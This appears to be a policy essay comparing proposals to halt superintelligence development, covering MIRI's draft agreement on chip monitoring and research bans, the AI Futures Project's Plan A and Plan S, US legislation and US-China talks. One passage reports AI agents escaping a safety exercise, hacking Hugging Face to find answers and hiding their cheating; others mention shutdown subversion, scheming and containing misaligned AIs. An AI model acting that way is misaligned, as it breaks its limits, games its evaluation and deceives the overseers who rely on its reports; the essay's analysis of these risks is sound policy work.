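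New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the necessary memory. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories in the world made the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, which adds places to watch but doesn't make the task hopeless.

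At the registered sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, which means running an already trained model. They would use cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic, and could rerun some of the declared work to check the results. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with 2025 methods, so slowing the connections between groups of chips would hinder training but still allow inference. Chips that report on their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but secure versions may take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need physical access, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

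This would be intrusive, but similar monitoring already exists in other industries. American nuclear power plants have resident government inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

### Why the agreement also restricts research

Suppose governments enforced all of this perfectly but allowed research to continue. Consider a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the largest runs of 2025. That is 500 times the legal limit. With a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the time until a legal run could match it is:

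ln 500 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years

In less than six years, a developer could train an equally capable model without breaking the rule. After just under ten years, training one would take only 10²² FLOP, or a week on 16 H100s, and would involve no inspector. A government could lower the limits every year to prevent this, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

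The limit would hold back such a model for about nine years if efficiency doubled each year, but for only 18 months if efficiency rose sixtyfold each year, the highest estimate cited in Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). That estimate comes from an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, and it describes how quickly developers catch up with a level that somebody else has already reached.

Progress might slow under a cap, since some methods help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers also need large experiments to test their ideas, since many that work on a small model fail on a big one.

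Even so, a lot of useful research needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation which found that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. That is below the agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters, so controlling chips would slow research but not stop it.

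The agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or for avoiding the limits in other ways
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

Within these categories, a division of the Technical Body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

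Checking what people are thinking about is much harder than checking what their chips are doing. In the 2025 talk, Scher called this one of the plan's weak points. Scher's later paper lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors at companies such as OpenAI, and software that scans code for prohibited methods. Some aren't ready, and Scher expects others may look undesirable on closer inspection. The main reason for optimism is that few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. As of 2025, the top AI companies had only about 5,000 technical staff.

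Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the 500-fold gap would take about 57 years to close instead of 5.7. Both assumptions are shaky, especially if AI systems can replace the missing researchers. But the calculation shows that a ban could be very valuable even if it didn't stop all research.

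### Export controls and enforcement

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, and the Technical Body would track the sales. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy from members, which would give them a reason to join, since membership would be the main way to get advanced chips. Any transfer of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the council's consent, because otherwise a country could join, build its own factories and leave. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the other members could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

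A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the answer didn't satisfy it, it could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which the host would have to allow within 24 hours of the council's call. The drafters based this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which, as Scher describes it, countries have no right to refuse. In MIRI's earlier draft treaty, a majority of the council could order such a visit. The 2025 agreement requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness because these two countries are the most able to run a large covert project. They would also gather their own intelligence, and a veto would look very suspicious, but other members might still not know what was in the building.

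If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop a project, whether or not the country running it had signed. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. The drafters cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

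Members would also promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. Neither nuclear power seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on one of its own data centres. The threat of a strike is more credible against smaller countries. Compliance between the two main members would depend mostly on both governments believing that superintelligence would be a disaster for whoever built it. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own projects would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. This may be true when the agreement begins, but their successors might not share the fear.

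### The dispute over the research ban

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that they are not enthusiastic about it. Some people who want a pause still think they are wrong to propose a ban, mainly because it might slow down alignment research too. Besides time, alignment researchers need computing power, money and talented colleagues, and they learn a lot from experiments on capable models. A ban on frontier research would probably reduce the supply of all of these and would prevent researchers from building better AI assistants to help with alignment.

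Supporters usually reply that the ban is narrow. Researchers could still study every model that existed before the agreement, the Technical Body could exempt safety evaluations, and teams could request more compute if they needed it. The drafters doubt that early human-level AI assistants could solve alignment quickly. More capable ones might, but building them would mean taking the risk that the halt is supposed to prevent, and nobody could be sure that those assistants were honestly trying to help.

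That reply is convincing for research on how existing models work, but less so for new ways of training them. Training on human feedback, which developers now use to make models follow instructions, came partly out of alignment research and also made the models far more useful. Under the agreement, officials could easily classify the next such technique as a method that significantly increases capability. Even if they didn't, nobody could use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the Technical Body had put it on the approved list, and the United States or China could veto that. The article on research lists medicine and climate science among the permitted fields but not alignment. An explicit exemption for alignment research would be an obvious improvement, although somebody would have to judge which projects qualified.

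One complaint is that nobody has defined what the ban covers. The agreement gives broad categories and leaves the rest to a committee, and Scher's study of verification also sets the question aside. Researchers might avoid harmless topics because they couldn't tell what was banned, and a government could stretch the definition to suppress work it disliked. The drafters reply that a fixed list would soon be out of date and would encourage people to look for new kinds of AI it didn't mention. They compare the committee with the American agency that decides which facts about nuclear weapons are secret.

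The comparison also shows how unsettled the law is. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, such facts are secret from the moment somebody discovers them, even in private. The US government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. A ban on AI research would affect far more people than the nuclear rules do, and much of the knowledge is already public. The committee could make the line clearer by publishing examples and answering researchers' questions in advance, but many researchers would have to guess at first.

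A third objection is that a single new idea could defeat chip tracking. The transformer reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump of that size, or an entirely different approach to AI, might come with almost no warning. This is plausible because people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

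Scher and colleagues agree, and give this as one of their reasons for restricting research. Their proposed agreement would also have the Technical Body test new models from the monitored range to see whether capability was rising at a given level of compute. If it was, the body's head could lower the limits immediately. However, these tests would reveal only what people had declared. If somebody secretly found a method that could produce superintelligence on a handful of chips, the agreement would probably fail. The research ban can only make such a discovery less likely.

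### When using a model becomes the danger

The agreement lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. The drafters warned that this would change once someone trained a model that could automate AI research, and that governments would then have to control inference as well as training.

Inference is harder to control because it needs far less hardware. Barnett, who helped draft the agreement, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore hold one of these models, so governments would have to find and monitor even smaller clusters.

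Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem, because training involves many copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Even a developer that deleted them all would still be under suspicion.

Inspectors would also need to know what models at the monitored sites were working on. They could search the models' work for prohibited research, or let the chips run only approved models. Scher thinks automating research would make verification harder, because AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but also easier, because there are fewer legal and moral objections to watching everything an AI system does.

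Barnett sets the limit early, counting a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. By the end of 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies, though people still directed the work. MIRI notes that OpenAI plans to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. By Barnett's definition, the strongest models may already be dangerous, and he argues that nobody has a reliable way to tell.

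Before governments could adopt the 2025 text now, they would have to decide which existing models anyone may run, which ones only monitored sites may run, and which ones companies must lock away. No agreement could recall models whose weights are already public. A halt would also affect ordinary users. Scher and colleagues could promise that people would keep the AI services they had, but programming is now one of the main uses of AI, and a programming assistant that can improve a company's website may also be able to improve a training algorithm. Somebody would have to monitor what customers ask the assistant to do to tell the two uses apart.

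## Could governments agree to one?

MIRI's agreement could take effect only if the United States and China both wanted it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development, and they drafted the agreement so that leaders could adopt it if that changed. A year later, AI is a subject of presidential summits and election campaigns, but the two countries have not agreed to limit what their companies may train.

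### How the plans expect a pause to begin

Scher and colleagues sketch a route with six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both countries start tracking chips and studying how to verify limits.
2. Officials set up secure channels. Every year they tell each other what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centres are, though they keep weights and algorithms secret. They also give notice before very large training runs.
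3. The two countries negotiate the limits and test inspection methods, and other countries begin to make commitments.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments direct people and money to the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

The drafters call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. Arms control has often developed in similar steps, and governments can take the first ones without committing to the last. But the stages have no dates, and the drafters argue in the same paper that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Chips also continue to spread while diplomats work to build confidence between governments.

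The drafters list steps governments could take now to save time later, including finding out where the chips are, funding research on chips that report their own use, setting up hotlines, and not building secret data centres. Each government should be tracking domestic clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement starts. Two countries that had done all this could probably move from the first stage to the fourth fairly quickly.

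Plan A relies on one large bargain instead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how the world might delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The winner makes a deal with China in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. *AI 2040* assumes that the American government chooses well but tries to portray everyone else realistically, so it has to explain why China would agree.

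In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that Chinese leaders would share American fears about social disruption and human extinction, and would also know that they were losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for them than defeat. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's reasoning that by 2029 the United States would lead in both capability and computing power, and that the extra computing power would widen its lead in capability. The summary adds that a treaty would be harder to reach if America lost its lead.

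Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he described hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as the Allied staffs were even while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. The alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trusting each other. But the Allies had a common enemy that was already killing their citizens in large numbers, whereas many officials today still doubt that superintelligence is a threat at all.

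A deal in 2029 would probably come too late on Kokotajlo's own forecast, because his median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, he said he might regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because domestic demand for regulation is already high. Campaigners for national bans have a similar route in mind, although most want much stricter rules.

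### What a partial pause would buy

Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months for an American pause assumes that no other country takes part. They think the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt on anyone else.

These figures come from comparisons of existing models, so they measure how long others would need to reach the current frontier. The drafters say it is unclear how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If that is right, a Chinese company might catch up in six months and then advance more slowly, because it would have nobody to follow. A unilateral pause could then gain more than six months, though it is not known how much more.

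Even so, six months is no longer than the pause the 2023 open letter called for, and would not justify a national law by itself. The better argument for such a law is that it would create the inspectors, chip register and working definitions that a later agreement would need.

Two years is more useful, and the United States and China would probably use that time to recruit other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that the two together could bring in nearly all of them by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where necessary. Most of the difficulty is therefore in getting the United States and China to agree.

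### Bills and elections in the United States

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

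Whether governments could agree to a ban depends heavily on how it defines the systems it covers. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. The ban extends to precursors, which are systems with dangerous abilities that might lead to superintelligence or a loss of control. One such ability is subverting a shutdown command, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

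The first test is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system could meet it without being better than people at anything. The strongest models of 2026 already match skilled people on a wide range of tasks. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would make today's AI illegal. The sponsors could fix this with a narrower definition, but they would then have to decide how close to superintelligence a company may go.

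Under the bill, the pause could end as soon as an agency had working rules, whether or not anyone had learned to align more capable systems. The bill provides no way to end its ban on superintelligence, so a later Congress would have to add conditions for lifting the ban before the law could be part of a path to safe superintelligence.

When Sanders announced the bill, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that its level of support was unclear. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The news site Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local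 races and ballot measures.

Any such law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A narrower bill may have a better chance. *Reason* reported that Casar's priority for the new Congress is a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Kokotajlo wants something similar, since preventing that process is the first aim of Plan A.

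Polls are weaker evidence than campaigners suggest. Guerreschi, who leads a group that lobbies for an AI treaty, puts support for "a strong international AI treaty" at 77% of American voters. That figure doesn't show support for a pause, because a treaty could be strong without pausing AI development. A useful poll would ask whether voters would give up better AI for ten years, or accept foreign inspectors in American data centres, and they may well say yes.

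### Talks between the United States and China

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted American export controls lifted. Later that year, the two countries did agree to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues use that agreement as the starting point for their first stage.

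By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Just before the meeting, Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026).

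The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the leaders chose to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". They also agreed to discuss a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

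Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work.

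These steps belong to the first stage of MIRI's route, and an incident system would belong to the second. Neither country gives up much by taking them. A pause would require both countries to count chips, open data centres to inspectors and delay training runs, and neither leader has publicly offered to do any of these.

In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public. An agency that can license these exports would be useful under a non-proliferation agreement, but the controls only limit what leaves China. Chinese companies could keep building more capable models at home, so the proposal is weak evidence that the government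 wants to slow down.

### Doubts inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

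Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees had already signed a petition in the summer calling for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging because they had previously planned to race.

Some executives have made similar offers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes two from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. If they meant it, an enforceable agreement would give them what they asked for, but their offers don't commit them to anything until those conditions are met. Sanders's office also notes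 that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

The New York Times reported in early December that the US government had sought a pause on a much smaller scale. The National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography after the companies found weaknesses in codes now in use. Under the request, a small team would do any further work in coordination with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

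So the American government can ask for a stop within days or weeks when it sees a specific danger. But the agency asked privately, and only about one field. Its plan would have left the knowledge under American control, which is nearly the opposite of what a joint pause would need.

### Rivalry, lobbying and money

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says people who worry about AI often tell him that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He noticed that many who make this argument begin by admitting they are not experts on China. The claim that China won't slow down is also largely untested, since no American president has publicly offered China a verified slowdown.

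But a serious offer might fail for other reasons. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and that Washington would refuse to give either. A deal that kept America decisively ahead would look like containment to Beijing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept permanent second place, and thinks the United States should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Threats might get China to negotiate, but they wouldn't persuade American politicians to give up a lead.

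A simple calculation shows what would persuade them. Suppose an American leader values winning the race at 1, losing it at 0 and a tie at 0.6, and expects an 80% chance of winning if the race doesn't end in catastrophe. If a catastrophe has probability p and is no worse than losing, then:

value of racing = 0.8 × (1 − p)

This falls below 0.6 when p exceeds 25%. A Chinese leader with the same values and a 20% chance of winning could expect at most 0.2 from racing, and would prefer the tie however safe the race was. The numbers are invented and ignore the risk that the deal fails, but they suggest that the leading country is harder to convince, and that its decision depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. Someone who considered extinction far worse than losing would accept the tie at a much lower p. Scher and colleagues think even 10% should be enough.

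Many people think the risk is far lower, at least for the near future. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to delay it.

Companies have reasons to encourage that view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology firms began to cite competition with China to avoid regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on fields such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind. Much more money is at stake now. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. However, the industry can't always buy the result it wants. Transformer's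 analysis of the midterms found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those in favour of AI safety did well.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors are not optimistic either, putting the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. In Axios' *First look* at the plan, Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

### Would a crisis change their minds?

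Supporters of a pause reply that political will can appear suddenly. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. In the Plan A scenario, a series of alarming AI releases convinces the American government that it has lost control of events.

The summer of 2026 provided a partial test. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They hid their cheating, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. By the end of September, Sanders and Casar had their bill and the two presidents had agreed to their dialogue. The incident doesn't fully explain these steps, since Sanders had proposed his data centre moratorium months earlier. But politicians clearly moved faster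 than they did after the open letter of 2023, which warned of dangers that nobody had yet seen.

So far, they have produced talks and a bill that has not passed. There is good evidence of a sudden change in attention, but still little evidence that governments will accept large sacrifices. A worse incident might change that, depending on the kind of incident. Both countries would have reason to fear an AI that escaped its developers' control, but an AI that found a way to break a rival's codes would give each government a reason to develop that ability first.

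A crisis might also come too late for MIRI's draft agreement if the model that causes the crisis can already automate AI research. Governments also can't set up an inspection system in the week after a crisis. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, less than a tenth of what Nvidia took in during that quarter. Governments could pay for it now, before deciding whether to pause.

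## Should AI stop improving at once, or reach expert level first?

People who want a treaty between the United States and China disagree about what developers should do once it takes effect. MIRI's draft would hold AI at roughly its current level until scientists know how to go further safely. The AI Futures Project would stop training for about a year, let AI improve slowly to top-expert level, and then begin the long pause. At that level, AI is about as capable as the best human experts in every field, but not more capable. Stopping early keeps AI weaker while people work on alignment, but that AI can also help them less.

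### Plan A year by year

Plan A assumes that, without a deal between the United States and China, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario chapter by chapter. In 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. The two countries make their deal in 2029, and both then stop all new training runs for up to about a year.

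People can keep using existing models during this stop. Owners of large data centres publish their purchases, their suppliers publish their sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most of the world has joined the agreement, whose members call themselves the Consortium.

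Under Plan A, companies must account for their chips if they own more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. That is 175 times the limit in MIRI's draft, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to find. But a cluster just under Plan A's limit could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's draft would ban, in about four days, while a cluster at MIRI's limit would need about two years. Plan A can set a looser limit because legal projects would soon move ahead of anything a small cluster could produce.

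Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Countries slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. Companies publish almost all of their research. Developers in many countries can catch up with the leaders, so that no company or government has the best AI to itself. Finally, progress should be reversible, so regulators steer developers away from new algorithms, which nobody can recall once they have spread, and towards larger training runs, which a government can stop by switching off the data centre.

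In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said companies would have to publish how they built each model, which alignment techniques they used, and the logs of the data centres where they trained it. Customers' conversations and the weights of the leading models would stay confidential. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would forbid people to publish methods that make AI much more capable.

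Plan A expresses the hope that publication will also slow the search for new algorithms, since a company gains less from a discovery it must share with its competitors. This is doubtful, because Google published the transformer freely and the rest of the field built on it, as a reader pointed out under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Another reader reported that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's six authors, now accepts that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

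In *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China set a joint ceiling on AI capability and raise it together from 2030 to 2035. Existing companies train the models in monitored data centres, and people everywhere can use the models. AI reaches top-expert level in 2035 instead of 2030, and the two countries then stop raising the ceiling.

Few people would experience this as a slowdown. Companies could still run more copies of the models and put them into more robots. In the scenario, governments end up limiting economic growth to one doubling a year. By the late 2030s, fewer than a fifth of Americans have a job, and a public dividend supports the rest. Meanwhile, vast numbers of AIs work on alignment. In 2040, regulators loosen the limits, people give some powers to AIs they have come to trust, and those AIs begin to build superintelligence.

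The final date is partly a storytelling device. Alexander writes that if the trusted AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure even a decade would be enough. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

### Plan S

*AI 2040* includes a shutdown, Plan S, among its alternatives. In the version it favors, developers stop making AI more capable for at least three to five years while governments agree on a safe way forward. Developers then resume, much more slowly than in Plan A, and go through top-expert level to superintelligence.

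Plan S is therefore not a permanent ban, although some of its supporters would like one. Eli Lifland, another of the six authors, thinks even a very stable halt should probably lead to superintelligence within 30 to 100 years. Pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain a danger while people waited.

The halt applies to new models, so people could keep finding uses for existing ones. Kokotajlo expects that today's AI alone would change the world over the next twenty years about as much as the internet did, because companies have barely begun to build on it.

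A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested a more drastic version, in which governments also dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them. If the agreement then failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would give a country little advantage under Plan A, could give it a large one if the world had stopped making chips.

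### The case for continuing to expert level

Lifland posted a comparison of the two plans after the scenario came out. He prefers Plan A mainly because the deal may not last. He puts the chance that it will collapse or be badly weakened within five years at roughly 35% to 40%. If it collapses after three years of Plan A, increasingly capable AIs will have worked on alignment and helped governments make better decisions, and researchers will have studied systems closer to those that could take over. Three years of Plan S would give people the same amount of time but much less useful help. Because Plan A also begins with a stop, the difference would come from about two years of further progress.

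Expert-level AIs could greatly speed up alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. But a billion AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might do it in a few years if they were honestly trying to help. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year. Most of this would be redundant, because researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment, but even a millionth of it would be 100,000 researcher-years.

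Continued progress could also protect the agreement. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the speed of the legal projects to stay ahead of any covert one. Kokotajlo still warns against going too fast, since a covert project would probably steal many of its ideas from the legal ones. Lifland guesses that better AIs would make the agreement more stable by helping to invent technologies that support it, but he admits that rapid progress might make it less stable.

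All of this depends on the paper's claim that people could contain expert-level AIs with fairly ordinary techniques, even if some of the AIs were misaligned.

Lifland has also estimated how the main plans in *AI 2040* would turn out if the United States attempted each of them from early 2029. Hamamoto reports his figures:

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
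|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal to slow down | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies, without sabotage | 45% | 25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% |

The table's estimates support a deal over a race, but Plan S is missing, so they don't show which kind of deal is better. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers. Kokotajlo is more optimistic and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%.

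### The case for stopping first

Several people who replied to Lifland preferred Plan S, partly because its rule is much simpler. Nobody would train a new AI until there was a very strong consensus that it was a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators would have to judge every increase in capability while companies waited impatiently. One person who replied argued that nobody yet knows how to write rules that separate a good safety case from a bad one.

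Lifland largely accepts this. He thinks a catastrophe caused by raising the ceiling too fast is more likely under Plan A, and he sees simplicity as the main advantage of Plan S. That advantage is partly temporary, since regulators would face the same decisions once development resumed. But they would have had several more years to prepare and could proceed more slowly.

The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for detailing how governments would monitor chips but including no real procedures for making decisions. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined what might happen as a result. An Indian company publishes a training method that makes its model smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Some academics suspect the model has also become smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. The American agency has only 200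 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time its officials make any progress with India, European and American companies seem to have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that models may have become more inclined to scheme. The president must then decide whether to threaten other countries over a slightly worse test score.

The reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half in this way. Good AI assistants might help, but regulators would still have to persuade foreign governments to act on weak evidence. A ban on all new training would leave regulators and foreign governments much less to argue about.

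Another reason for stopping is to break the AI companies' momentum. A company now finishes one model and starts on the next, so a stop of about a year might only delay the next one. The argument's proponent thought it would take several years before people saw training a new AI as dangerous and unusual. Human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power show that societies can hold a technology back. But cloning never became a major industry, whereas investors have already spent enormous sums on AI and would lobby hard for a restart.

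Expert-level AIs may also be too dangerous to use, or less helpful than Plan A assumes. One person who replied to Lifland doubted that dozens of companies would apply the best safety techniques every time for years, and argued that current AIs are not getting better at the things that limit alignment research most. If researchers mainly lack deep new ideas, Plan A might greatly increase the danger without bringing a solution much closer. Plan A would also take both countries past an obvious place to stop, and they might find it harder to agree on another.

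Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of how stable a halt would have to be for Plan S to come out ahead. Suppose it has a 95% chance of avoiding a takeover if the halt lasts as long as researchers need, and otherwise ends in a race with his 25% chance. If *s* is the probability that the halt lasts, Plan S beats Plan A when:

0.95*s* + 0.25(1 − *s*) > 0.72

This requires *s* to be above 67%. The 95% is invented. A race that followed several years of preparation would also probably be safer than one without them, and if the chance of surviving it were 40%, Plan S would need only a 58% chance of lasting. Someone who kept the original 25% for the race but gave Plan A only an even chance would prefer Plan S whenever *s* was above 36%. So people with similar fears about AI can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about politics.

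Supporters of Plan S also think governments would find it easier to adopt than Plan A. Kokotajlo guesses that Plan A is more feasible and more stable, but he told 80,000 Hours that nobody really knows and that he might switch if he turned out to be wrong. So far, American politicians have been more interested in simple bans. Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, has no stage in which companies reach expert level together.

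### Krier's objection

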